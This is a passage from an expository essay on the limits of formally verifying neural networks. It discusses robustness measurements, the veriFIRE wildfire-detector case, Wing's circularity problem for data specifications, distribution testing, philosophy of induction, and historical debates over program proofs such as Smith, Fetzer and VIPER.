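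Their simplest example is a classifier with one input, trained on five points, whose class changes at 0.6946. The nearest training point is 0.7, so the classifier is locally robust at all five points for any radius below 0.0054, but it is not robust at 0.6946 for any radius. They conclude that experiments that declare a network robust after checking sampled points are necessarily wrong, including those in the verification competition. This goes too far as a criticism of the individual proofs, because a proof at 0.7 doesn't cover robustness at 0.6946. But the example does show that robustness at the sampled points doesn't imply robustness everywhere.

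How often real inputs lie close to such a boundary matters in practice, but estimating this requires a distribution of inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that one then has to trust the inferred distribution to represent the possible inputs faithfully.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured how close images in standard data sets lie to a decision boundary. They searched for the largest perturbation of each image that the network provably tolerates, which they call its critical ε, rather than fixing one radius. They searched up to 200 values between 0.001 and 0.399, narrowing the range after each verifier call. The main experiment covered twelve MNIST networks with ordinary training, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, except those a network misclassified before any perturbation.

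The choice of radius can change which network looks more robust. At a radius of 0.012, one network was robust on all the training images it had classified correctly, and another on 93% of them. At 0.04, the first was robust on only 49% and the second on 66%.

An image whose classification is hard to change in one network may be easy to change in another. On training images, the rank correlation of critical ε between two networks averaged 0.55, where 1 would mean that both networks ranked the images identically. On test images, it averaged 0.39 and was as low as 0.13 for one pair. So a robustness proof for an image in one network is weak evidence that the same image is robust in another, even when both networks were trained on the same data.

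Bosman and colleagues are more optimistic about new images. For each of the twelve networks, they found no significant difference between the critical ε values of training and test images. For eleven of them, the values were compatible with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. They suggest using this distribution to estimate robustness on unverified images.

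This would save a lot of computation, but the evidence is weak. A test on at most 100 images per network can easily miss a moderate departure from the curve, and most networks trained to resist adversarial examples did not follow it.

### From pixel changes to weather and new cameras

Real inputs often change in ways that have little to do with small, independent changes to pixels. Fog, for example, affects the whole picture at once. Suppose it blends every pixel with a light grey of brightness 0.8, so that at strength a, a pixel of brightness v becomes

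(1 − a)v + 0.8a.

On CIFAR-10, a common verification radius is 8/255, so the guarantee covers only images in which no pixel changes by more than about 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Light fog can exceed this limit. If an image is blended with 4% fog of brightness 0.8, a black pixel brightens by 0.032. A new camera or hospital scanner with a slightly different contrast setting can also exceed the limit. If it multiplies brightness by 1.1, any pixel above about 0.31 changes too much.

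Most of the ball of inputs that the verifier must cover is pixel noise that no fog or scanner would produce. An error on even one of these noisy inputs still prevents a proof of robustness.

A proof of robustness to small pixel changes implies nothing about fog. Networks with large provable margins may still tend to perform better in fog, or on images from new cameras or new hospitals. That is an empirical question, and it can't be settled from the critical ε values, because Bosman and colleagues changed only pixels and took their training and test images from the same collections. The traffic-sign network did much worse on Chinese signs than on German ones, so a change of source can greatly reduce performance, but this result doesn't show whether a provably more robust network would have lost less.

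Verifiers can handle fog directly if someone writes it as a formula. In the example, the input set would be all versions of one photograph with a between 0 and, say, 0.3. The blending is linear in a, so it can become an extra first layer of the network, and the verifier then searches over one number instead of thousands of pixels. An engineer can compare this assumption about fog with photographs taken in fog.

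### An industrial case: wildfire detection

The veriFIRE project, a collaboration between the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the defence company Elbit Systems, applied this construction to an airborne wildfire detector. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two networks. The first searches infrared images for suspicious regions. The second receives a 25-by-25-pixel crop from two successive frames and returns a confidence score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm. The project verified properties of the second network, which has about 92,000 parameters.

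One requirement was that a stronger fire should never make the detector less confident. The researchers took crops from real flight recordings without fires and added an artificial fire signal t to the second frame. With b for the background, the input is

x(α) = b + αt, with α between 1 and 2,

where t is zero in the first frame. An extra layer in front of the network computes x(α) from α, so each query has a single number as its input. The query requires the score at every α to be at least the score at α = 1.

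This is weaker than the original requirement. The query would still succeed if the score rose until α = 1.5 and then dropped most of the way back, even though confidence would be falling as the fire grew stronger.

The other requirement concerned blur. An early fire seen from far away is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its energy over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The pattern depends on the fire's exact position within the central pixel and on small manufacturing differences between sensors. The query has two inputs for the position, one for the blur and one for the fire's intensity. It requires the score to stay at or above the alarm threshold for every combination of inputs within given limits.

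| Requirement | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger fire never scores below the starting level | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
| Fire stays at or above the alarm threshold for all permitted blur | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

Each row adds up to 2,011 queries, one per background, although Refaeli and colleagues also give 1,698 as the number of blur queries. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved every intensity query within five minutes. Three more inputs and a second network in front of the detector made the blur queries much harder, and 62% of them reached the four-hour limit.

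The detector failed the intensity requirement on 44% of the backgrounds. It would not necessarily miss 44% of fires, because a score can fall below its starting level and still be high enough for an alarm. The blur counterexamples are more worrying because each is a simulated fire that the detector would miss. The team examines counterexamples to find which backgrounds or fire signals cause the failures, and uses the results to collect training data and retrain the network.

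These specifications have inputs that someone can check by measurement, unlike a ball in pixel space with a radius of 8/255. The sensor manufacturer supplied the blur function and checked it in the laboratory, where its error was negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

The proofs still leave out much of the system. The project did not verify the first network, and if that network fails to detect a fire, the second never receives the crop. The verifier could not process the manufacturer's blur function, so the researchers trained a small network to approximate it. The approximation error was below the noise level on the data they checked, but they have not yet verified the approximation over the whole range of inputs.

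Refaeli and colleagues used simulation to set the lower limit of the intensity range at a level the detector already classified correctly, so the range depends partly on the detector itself. This is a sensible way to check whether detection is reliable above that level, but it excludes fainter fires that the system might also encounter. They keep the exact limits for intensity and blur confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with real fires.

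The fires are artificial, and only the backgrounds come from flights. Each query also fixes every background pixel exactly. If the aircraft photographed the same hillside a moment later, ordinary sensor noise would change the pixel values slightly, and the new image would lie outside the verified set. The project replaced data as specification with a physical description for the fire signal, but the background is still a single recorded example, with no allowance for even small perturbations.

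## Can an assumption about unseen inputs be justified without circularity?

The wildfire project could describe its fires physically because the manufacturer had measured the sensor's blur. For most inputs nobody has such a description, so developers use the data they already have to infer what inputs a system will receive. In *Trustworthy AI*, Jeannette Wing (2020) asks whether an assumption inferred this way can be trusted.

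### The circle in D, M ⊨ P

Wing writes the verification problem for a learned model as D, M ⊨ P, where M is the model, P the required property and D a specification of the data. She separates the available data, which developers use for training and testing, from the unseen data that the model will receive later. D can specify a single distribution or a class of distributions, in which case P must hold for every member of the class. She does not require P to hold under all distributions, because a model only has to work for those that real phenomena produce.

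Specifying unseen data takes assumptions, and these may be the ones that developers already made when they built M. So, she asks, "How can we trust the specification of D?" The circle has four steps:

1. Developers collect data and train M, assuming that later inputs will resemble the data.
2. They need D for the proof. Since they have no later inputs yet, they estimate D from the same data, under the same assumption.
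3. They prove that M has property P under D.
4. They conclude that M will have property P on later inputs.

The conclusion requires the assumption in step 1 to be true, and nothing in steps 2 and 3 tests it.

The proof in step 3 is not circular, but M and D come from the same source, so a single error can spoil both. In the two-input example, a sensor bias raised the failure rate from 0.62% to 6.7%. Suppose the bias appears only in rain, and the developers recorded all their readings in a dry month. Repeating the proof or drawing more readings from that month will still give them about 0.62%. A week of readings in the rain would expose the error.

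Wing compares this with the older form E, M ⊨ P, in which engineers also have to assume that E, their description of the environment, is correct. But in conventional software, they can often base that description on an independent source. In one of her examples, M is a device driver and E is a model of the operating system, whose code engineers can consult. When the inputs are photographs of streets, engineers have to base the description mainly on other photographs of streets.

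Wing suggests two ways to avoid the circularity: check D by a separate method, such as a statistical test, or start with a specification small or simple enough for people to inspect and then refine it repeatedly. Both suggestions also appear in the published version of the essay (Wing, 2021) and in her keynote talk *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2024). She describes them only briefly and leaves open how much they can achieve.

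### How much can samples show about a distribution?

A statistical check compares D with inputs from operation. The basic version is called identity testing. As *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) defines it, a tester receives a known distribution D and samples from an unknown distribution p. With high probability, the tester must accept if p equals D and reject if the two are at least ε apart. If they differ by less than ε, it may do either.

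The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. A network's failure is an event, so if p and D are within ε of each other, the failure rates under them differ by at most ε.

With n possible outcomes, the number of samples needed in the worst case is of the order of

√n / ε².

*Quantum Closeness Testing* (2019) credits this result to Valiant and Valiant. The result is tight, meaning no test can do better in general. *Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently* (2009) mentions a pair of distributions that shows where the square root comes from. One is uniform over all n outcomes, and the other over a random half of them. They are 0.5 apart, a very large difference.

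Let n be 10,000. Ten samples will nearly always be ten different outcomes under either distribution, so they provide almost no information. The only useful evidence is repeats, which are twice as common when only half the outcomes can occur. Repeats only start to appear once the number of samples approaches √n, here 100. With 400 samples, the expected number of repeated pairs is about 8 if all the outcomes can occur and 16 if only half can, which is enough of a difference to make a reasonable guess.

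There are n = 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a test that needs about √n samples would need 2^392, or about 10^118. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Real digits are far more concentrated than a uniform distribution, and testing a concentrated distribution D can take many fewer samples. However, the tester needs to know D, and nobody can write down the distribution of handwritten digits.

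In practice, developers have one sample from development and another from operation, and want to know whether both come from the same distribution. This is even harder to test. *Quantum Closeness Testing* gives the number of samples needed to compare two unknown distributions as the larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √n/ε². For the small images, n^(2/3) is about 10^157.

Structural assumptions greatly reduce these numbers. If all 784 pixels were independent, 784 numbers would describe the distribution. Researchers use weaker assumptions, such as a Bayesian network, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. According to *Uniformity Testing for the Monomer-Dimer Model* (2026), Canonne, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart showed that the number of samples then grows only polynomially with the number of variables. *Testing Ising Models* (2016) reports a similar saving for Ising models,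 in which binary variables influence each other in pairs. But structure does not always help enough, and researchers have also proved hardness results for some Ising models.

These tests can determine whether p equals D only if p has the assumed structure. Suppose D consists of two independent pixels, each black half the time. In the real images, each pixel is also black half the time, but the two always match. A test that assumes independence and checks only how often each pixel is black will accept D, although the real distribution is at a total variation distance of 0.5 from it. The tester therefore has to justify the assumed structure, and if the justification is that the development data had that structure, the argument is circular again.

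Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, reaches a compatible conclusion using logic. He treats each possible data set as a possible world in which a specification is true or false. Checking a specification on a finite test set takes time proportional to the set's size, but checking it on the infinite data set that represents the true distribution is generally impossible.

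Narrower questions need much less data to answer. Suppose an engineer has proved a property for an input set X and fixed X in advance. If 300 independent inputs from operation all fall inside X, the engineer can be 95% confident that less than 1% of inputs from that distribution fall outside it. The same 300 inputs are enough whether each consists of two sensor readings or a million pixels, because the engineer only checks whether each input is in X. The check may also show that X misses most inputs. For example, if X is the union of the balls of radius 0.05 around the MNIST training images, all the test images fall outside it.

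Wing lists other statistical tools, including predictive checking, which compares artificial data generated from D with real data. If real street scenes are often darker than anything D produces, D is wrong, but even if brightness matches, D may be wrong about a feature that nobody compared. A statistical check can therefore avoid circularity for the features it covers, provided that the real data are new and come from the conditions of use, not from the data used to produce M and D.

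### Refining a specification that people can inspect

Wing takes her other suggestion from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard method for verifying programs. The verifier analyses a simplified version of the program that allows more behaviour than the program does. When it finds a counterexample, it checks whether the real program can behave that way. If so, it has found a bug. If not, it makes the simplified version more precise and tries again.

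An engineer can apply the same loop to an input specification by writing down a box of sensor readings and running the verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the engineer asks whether that combination of readings could occur, and then either repairs the network or removes the combination from the box. This can be productive. Counterexamples for the collision-avoidance networks, for instance, exposed a faulty requirement.

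However, a counterexample can reveal that the input set is too large, but never that it is too small. In the two-input example, the verifier proves the property for the box with x₂ between 0.1 and 0.9, so it reports no counterexample and the loop stops. Any lower readings in rain are outside the box, so the verifier never checks them. To enlarge the box, the engineer needs field records or knowledge of how water affects the sensor.

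The loop also needs someone to judge whether a counterexample is realistic. In program verification, people can check this against the program, but no such reference exists for the inputs of a vision system. A team under pressure to finish a proof has a motive to call the counterexamples that block it unrealistic and exclude them. Refinement therefore works best for a few well-understood quantities, and it still depends on outside evidence about which values occur.

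### Induction and the no-free-lunch theorems

Even a perfect statistical check covers only inputs that have already arrived. Wing's circle is a special case of a problem that the philosopher David Hume described in the eighteenth century. Hume argued that nothing can justify inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. Logic cannot justify the inference, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, because the argument "this has worked so far" already assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

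One reply is that the circularity argument applies to every empirical claim. It gives no more reason to doubt an assumed input distribution than to doubt the strength of steel, which people rightly rely on when they drive over bridges. This reply is fair, but it does not explain why some inferences from data are so much better than others.

The philosopher John Norton responds to the circularity problem by arguing that facts about the subject matter, rather than a universal rule, justify an inductive inference. A few measurements of the melting point of bismuth support a conclusion about all bismuth, because samples of a chemical element are alike in the relevant way. The same number of measurements on wax supports very little, because waxes differ in composition.

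Norton's critics object that the facts about elements rest on earlier inductions, which need justifying too. That may be a serious objection for Hume's purposes, but it matters less for Wing's question, because the evidence supporting D, though still inductive, then comes from optics, medicine or meteorology and not from M's training data.

Machine learning usually assumes that training inputs and later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) say that testing this assumption requires vast data sets and computing resources, so developers mainly justify it with domain knowledge. They add that some sciences, such as structural biology, standardise their data so heavily that the assumption holds by design. Where that is possible, it is better than any inference, because standardising the data makes the assumption true.

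The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert made famous, are often read as a mathematical version of Hume's argument. Suppose there are four possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of three. Two complete labellings fit the data, one for each possible label of the fourth input. Averaged over both, any prediction for that input is right half the time. The theorems extend this result to larger problems, showing that no learning method beats any other on unseen inputs when performance is averaged over all possible labellings. Freiesleben and Grote conclude that it makes little sense to require robustness under every deployment distribution, since performance will always drop on some of them.

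The average is questionable because it gives a labelling with no pattern the same weight as one in which similar images have similar labels. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald made a stronger reply in 2021. They argue that many learning methods need a model as an input, and that this model carries the assumptions about the problem. Such a method can be justified relative to its model, whatever the theorems imply about methods without assumptions. The schema D, M ⊨ P has this form, since the guarantee is relative to D. The theorems show that some assumption is necessary, but not that all assumptions are equally arbitrary.

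Deployment can also make a correct assumption false. Freiesleben and Grote discuss performative prediction, in which a model's outputs change its later inputs. Some loan applicants learn which features improve their chances under a model and adjust them. If a hospital uses a model to decide which Covid patients to treat first, people who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere, so the patient population will differ from the one in the training data. In such cases D depends on M. Retraining on the new inputs may start another round of changes, and the stable states researchers have identified require demanding conditions. Domain knowledge gathered before deployment helps only if it includes how people will react to the model.

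### Which population does an input come from?

Any input belongs to many populations at once, and the failure rate may differ between them. A photograph of a traffic sign may show a German sign, have been taken at dusk and come from a scratched camera. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between these populations the reference class problem.

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) gives the medical example of a detector that recognises Covid well but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Suppose the detector flags every patient with either disease and nobody else. If the general population has 100 patients with Covid for every one with SARS, about 99% of the positive results there are correct. In a hospital with 50 patients of each kind, only half are correct. A patient who tests positive in that hospital belongs to both groups, so someone has to decide which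 percentage applies.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This sensible advice favours the hospital's own figures, but narrow classes contain few cases. If only 50 of 10,000 test images show signs photographed at dusk through a scratched lens, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error margin of 19 percentage points for that group, compared with 1.4 for the whole set.

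Formal verification handles this problem better than statistics does. A proof over a set X holds for every input in X, whichever population the input comes from. If the input is a list of sensor readings and X is a box, a program can check whether the input lies in X, so the operator doesn't need a reference class. This works when the postcondition is the behaviour people want. It fails for properties such as local robustness, because a network can be robust and still give the wrong answer.

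For probabilistic guarantees, a partial solution is to require the property in every relevant group. If the failure rate is at most 1% in each group, it is at most 1% in any mixture of them, so nobody has to estimate the proportions. This is Wing's version that uses a class of distributions instead of a single distribution D. It removes the need to agree on how common SARS is, but whoever lists the groups must still think to include SARS.

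### Open systems and partial confirmation

Earth scientists had a related argument about computer models of groundwater and climate, which governments were using to judge, for example, whether a nuclear waste site would be safe. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can verify such models. By verification they mean establishing that a model is true of nature. They accept that people can prove things about purely formal structures, so their target corresponds to E or D and not to the proof about M. (James Fetzer had already made a related argument about computer programs in 1988, which they cite.)

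Their main reason is that natural systems are open, so things outside the model can affect the result. They give the example of someone who sincerely says "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home" but then has to leave because of a death in the family, a possibility the statement left out.

They also argue that data do not single out one model, and that two errors in a model can cancel so that a faulty model looks right. The two-input network shows how data can fail to single out one input distribution. One candidate for D is the normal distribution with mean 0.5, and another is the same except that a wet sensor produces a reading of −0.1 in 2% of cases. If the second is true, a log of 100 readings still has a 13% chance of containing no wet one. Such a log fits both candidates, but the failure rate is 0.62% under the first and 2.6% under the second.

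Some hydrologists tune a model on half of their data and test it on the other half, much as machine learning developers use training and test sets. If the model passes, they call it verified. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually fails at first and that the modellers then tune it again, which makes the second half part of the calibration. The same happens to a test set when developers keep adjusting a network until it scores well on that set.

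The past performance of such models supports their caution. They cite a review of five studies that compared earlier predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, and in several cases the modellers had tuned the model on a short record that did not include the full range of natural conditions. Five studies is few, and groundwater over decades is harder to predict than tomorrow's camera images, but the dry month in the sensor example is the same kind of mistake.

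Oreskes and colleagues accept that a model can be confirmed to a degree, which grows with the number and variety of its successful predictions. Rykiel (1996), writing about ecological models, notes that some authors regard validation as essential and others as impossible. Part of the dispute is about words, because if validation means gathering evidence that a model fits, it is what Oreskes and colleagues call confirmation. Their argument allows this but rules out treating the result as final.

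The philosopher Wendy Parker, who has written about climate models, offers a more substantial reply. She argues that a model should be judged by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, not by whether it is true or accurate in every respect. For example, a map of an underground railway is useful to passengers even though its distances are wrong.

This changes what developers have to show about D. If the purpose is to show that the two-input network fails on at most 1% of inputs, D only has to be right about how often x₂ is zero or less. D may be badly wrong about the readings between 0.3 and 0.7 without affecting the guarantee. The error about the wet sensor makes D inadequate, even though it moves only 2% of the probability. An engineer can therefore concentrate on checking how often low readings occur, which takes few samples.

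Researchers working on nuclear waste had earlier proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this assumes the regulations themselves are adequate. Someone also has to decide what level of error is acceptable, which is a social question as much as a statistical one.

The objection holds against badly chosen purposes, but not against stating a purpose openly. Parker's view faces a harder problem, because the claim that a model will be adequate tomorrow is also a prediction. Oreskes and colleagues recommend testing a model even in circumstances unlike those of its intended use, because success there supports its basic assumptions and failure reveals their limits. By this reasoning, an engineer who expects only dry weather still has a reason to test the sensor in rain.

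### Reliability, knowledge and robustness

If the evidence for D is good and the network is nearly always right, reliabilists say that this is enough to trust a particular output, because on their view a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Vandenburgh argues that trust requires more, because an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

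His main example is a Covid detector trained on two collections of X-rays, one from patients with Covid and one from patients without. The collections also differed in how much space the images showed above the patient's shoulders, and the detector used this difference. The detector may be right most of the time, but partly by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

He makes this precise with the safety condition from the theory of knowledge. A belief is safe if it is also true in all similar situations in which the person would hold it. The belief about the time is unsafe because a minute later the clock would show the same time and be wrong. In the hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct diagnosis of Covid is unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same result.

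Safety resembles local robustness in that both concern situations near the actual one. But safety requires the output to be true in every nearby situation where it stays the same, so the output may change, and should change where it would otherwise be false.

They also measure nearness differently. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, the situation is almost the same, but the pixels of the X-ray change a great deal. A hacker could also replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's. The pixel distance between the copy and the original is then zero, although the situation is very different from ordinary hospital practice. So a proof for a ball in pixel space does not establish that an output is safe. Vandenburgh thinks safety requires resistance only to the adversarial examples that are likely in the place of use, since people can be fooled too. Whether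 an output is safe therefore again depends on which inputs occur there.

A reliabilist can reply that safety is hard to apply because nobody has defined the distance between possible situations, whereas anyone can measure accuracy. Vandenburgh concedes that no formal definition is ready. His condition is still useful for choosing an input specification, because it concerns errors that could easily happen, such as when a patient stands differently, rather than all inputs that are close in pixels.

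Freiesleben and Grote avoid the question of knowledge and ask what the word "robust" leaves out. On their account, one must name a target that should stay stable, a modifier that may change, the domain of changes to consider and a tolerance. If T is the target's value before the change and Tₘ its value after someone sets the modifier to m, robustness means that

d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in the domain,

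where d measures the difference and α is the tolerance. The table applies this to two cases. The list of scanners and the tolerance of two points are only examples.

| | Local robustness of an image classifier | Robustness to a change of scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Predicted class | Accuracy in use |
| Modifier | Pixel values of one image | Distribution of the images |
| Domain | All changes of up to ε per pixel | Images from five listed scanners |
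| Tolerance | None | Two percentage points |

The scheme clearly shows that a proof in the middle column is no evidence for the claim in the right column. It does not help anyone choose the domain, which Freiesleben and Grote leave to the user and the context.

*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a stronger notion of robustness could make that choice unnecessary. Boetius and Leue object that global robustness forces a network to give the same answer everywhere. Their objection still applies when the requirement covers only realistic images, as long as any realistic image can be changed gradually into any other without passing through unrealistic ones.

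His main theorem drops the assumption that realistic images are connected. It shows that four general principles that seem desirable for robustness and trustworthiness can all hold only for trivial behaviour, which a model exhibits always or never. He considers a fixed range of robustness too strong and a range that varies freely from input to input too weak, and regards a probabilistic version as a promising compromise. That version needs probabilities for the inputs near a given one, so someone again has to specify a distribution and find evidence for it.

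## What did the dispute over program proofs settle?

Computer scientists were arguing about what a proof can establish long before anyone tried to verify a neural network. In the 1969 paper that introduced his logic for reasoning about programs, Tony Hoare predicted that once people had proved the correctness of a program, the compiler that translates it into machine instructions, and the hardware, they could rely on the results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". The University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a bibliography of the dispute that followed, quotes him at the top. Hoare allowed for hardware failure but assumed that the specification was right.

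### Who would read a 20,000-line proof?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was bound to fail because its supporters misunderstood how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. On their account, writing the proof is only an early step. The author explains it to colleagues, referees examine it, and other mathematicians restate the result, generalise it and use it in their own work. Mathematicians become more confident in the theorem as it survives this scrutiny and use.

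The process can be slow. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists reached contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find an error in the other's. Then a third group produced a new proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

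De Millo and colleagues thought that no such process could develop around program proofs, because these are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification that nobody would read, so people could only accept it on faith or ignore it. They also pointed out that real specifications are long and keep changing (the French national railway had more than 3,000 pay rates), and that changing one line of a program could mean starting the proof again. They considered a fully automatic verifier out of the question, and predicted that if someone did build one, it would answer "NOT VERIFIED" for every real program.

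De Millo et al. offered mostly informal evidence. The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper*, a set of course notes, points out that they argue from their own experience and show only one short example from a verification. Even so, according to Computational Complexity (2021), a blog that reported on a later debate about the paper, it reduced funding for program verification and discouraged students from entering the field.

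The prediction about automatic verifiers was wrong, and mechanical checking has removed much of the need to read long proofs. In the 1970s Robin Milner developed a system called LCF, which treats theorems as a protected kind of data. Only a small core of the system can create a theorem, and only by applying a rule of logic to theorems it already has. A mistake elsewhere in the system may prevent a proof but cannot produce a false theorem. A sceptic can therefore examine the core and the statement of the theorem instead of reading the 20,000 lines.

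People still have to do that examining, and they trust the core partly because many of them use it for many different proofs. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accept that proof and programming are social activities, and argue that formal verification can support this collaboration.

Richard Lipton looked back on the 1979 paper with mixed feelings in *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton 2019), but he still asks, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" The 1979 paper had raised this problem in two ways. First, the requirement for a program starts as an informal idea, so the step from that idea to a formal text must also be informal. Second, a proof that a program meets its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, its developers revise the program to fit the specification,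 or the specification to fit the program, until the two agree. Better proof checking does not help with either problem.

### The Moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its signals were reflecting off the rising Moon. The designers had not foreseen this. The officers who assessed the warning doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

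In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asks whether a proof of the warning software would have stopped it from mistaking the Moon for missiles. He thinks not, because designers who did not think of the Moon when they wrote the program would probably not have thought of it when they wrote the specification. The program and the specification rely on the same model of the world, here one in which strong radar echoes come from missiles. A proof shows that the two agree, but not that the model fits the world, so Smith proposes replacing the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

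Even a simple specification can miss what its author meant. In Smith's example, a program for factoring a number C is specified to return A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves that the program meets this specification, then tries it on 14 and gets 1 and 14. If the specification is changed to exclude 1 as a factor, a program that returns −1 and −14 still passes. Smith still considers such proofs useful, because trying to prove something often exposes confusion in the model.

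This still happens with modern tools. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* discusses a collection of proved programs that pad text to a given width. One adds too few dashes before a Hebrew letter with vowel marks, because a computer stores the letter and its marks as several characters while a reader sees one.

A specification also relies on unwritten assumptions about use. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its contents between 3 and 6 degrees. The contract does not rule out a refrigerator that throws objects across the kitchen, or cover a customer who puts a running toaster inside and complains about the temperature. Simulation doesn't solve this problem, because a simulator is built from a model too. For example, testing the Thule software against a simulated sky without a Moon would not have revealed its error.

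Ladkin, who works on system safety, reads Smith as holding that a design based on a model cannot have a rigorous proof at all. Smith's text supports the weaker claim that the proof can be rigorous but covers only the relation between the program and the model. Smith adds that no theory exists of the relation between the model and the world. Statistical checks on field data cover only parts of that relation.

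### A program and the machine that runs it

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (Fetzer 1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer causes physical events, and no deduction can guarantee how those events will turn out. He concluded that no method, even in theory, can guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability.

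These three objections concern different failures, though people often group them together. The table applies them to the two-input network from the earlier examples, which should return "positive" for readings near (1, 0.5).

| Objection | What could go wrong | How an engineer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can properly check the proof (De Millo and colleagues) | A bug in the verifier makes it accept a false claim | Have a separate program check the proof |
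| The model may not fit the world (Smith) | A wet sensor turns 0.5 into −0.1 | Record readings in rain |
| The machine may not behave like the program (Fetzer) | A faulty memory chip changes one of the weights | Test the hardware |

Ten researchers responded angrily to Fetzer's article in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), a letter to the journal that had published it. They complained that he had misrepresented their goal, because verification was never meant to provide an absolute guarantee. Hoare's remark about the electronics supports them. One of the ten, the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson, later made Smith's point herself. As egdaylight quotes her, formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She could consistently reject Fetzer's argument and accept Smith's.

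Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, also wrote to the journal in 1989 and returned to the subject in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson 2025). He accepts that theorems are about models, but points out that physicists prove theorems about models too, and that their models are good enough to land people on the Moon. In his view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verified software needs no testing.

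Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a short refutation of the claim that verifying a program is impossible. Every program, including one running on real hardware, satisfies a specification that is true whatever happens, and the proof takes one step. This shows that verification is not strictly impossible, but such a specification also permits every failure. A broken machine can violate any specification that rules something out, so the part of Fetzer's thesis that matters to engineers still holds.

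People can measure how well proofs about a model carry over to a running program. CompCert is a compiler whose central part has a machine-checked proof. Researchers at the University of Utah tested it and other compilers on randomly generated programs, and a reader's comment on Lipton's post quotes their results. They found errors in the central part of every other compiler they tried, but none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. Paulson notes that researchers found bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. The test results are strong evidence for one compiler, and Fetzer said that claims about machines require this kind of evidence.

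### VIPER

The British microprocessor VIPER became the subject of a legal dispute over what a proof covers. The Ministry of Defence's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed it in the 1980s for uses such as aircraft and reactor control, where a fault could kill. According to *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie 1991), a sociologist's account of the case, VIPER was the first microprocessor on the market whose design was claimed to be proved correct.

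The designers specified VIPER at four levels of detail. The top level stated what each instruction should do. The next broke the instructions into major steps, the third described the chip as connected blocks, and the lowest listed its logic gates. A complete proof would have to connect each level to the next.

In *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* (1987), Cohn used a version of Milner's LCF to prove the top two levels equivalent. She then completed only part of the proof for the block level. To get from blocks to gates, the designers used a method they called intelligent exhaustion, which simulates enough cases to determine how each part behaves. Nobody completed a formal proof from the top level down to the gates.

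Cohn and Paulson had both signed the same letter against Fetzer. In 1989 Cohn also published a critique of the claims made about verified systems. Paulson recommends it over Fetzer's article because it avoids the philosophy and concentrates on statements that exaggerate what has been proved.

Charter Technologies, a small company that sold development tools for the VIPER chip, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991. It alleged that the Ministry had misrepresented the chip by claiming that its design had been proved correct. The Ministry contested this. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof.

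The experts also disagreed about what should count as a proof. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, warned against reserving the word "proof" for derivations in a formal logic, because most of mathematics would then count as unproved. His view of mathematics was much the same as the one De Millo and colleagues had used to attack verification, but he used it to defend a broader meaning of the word.

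*Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie 1996) distinguishes two standards of proof. A formal proof is a chain of steps in a logical system, and its authority comes from logic. A rigorous argument convinces competent mathematicians, and its authority comes from mathematics. Only part of VIPER's design had a formal proof, but someone who accepted rigorous arguments could make a better case that the whole design had been proved. MacKenzie also warns that specialists should resist the temptation, created by buyers and regulators, to claim certainty.

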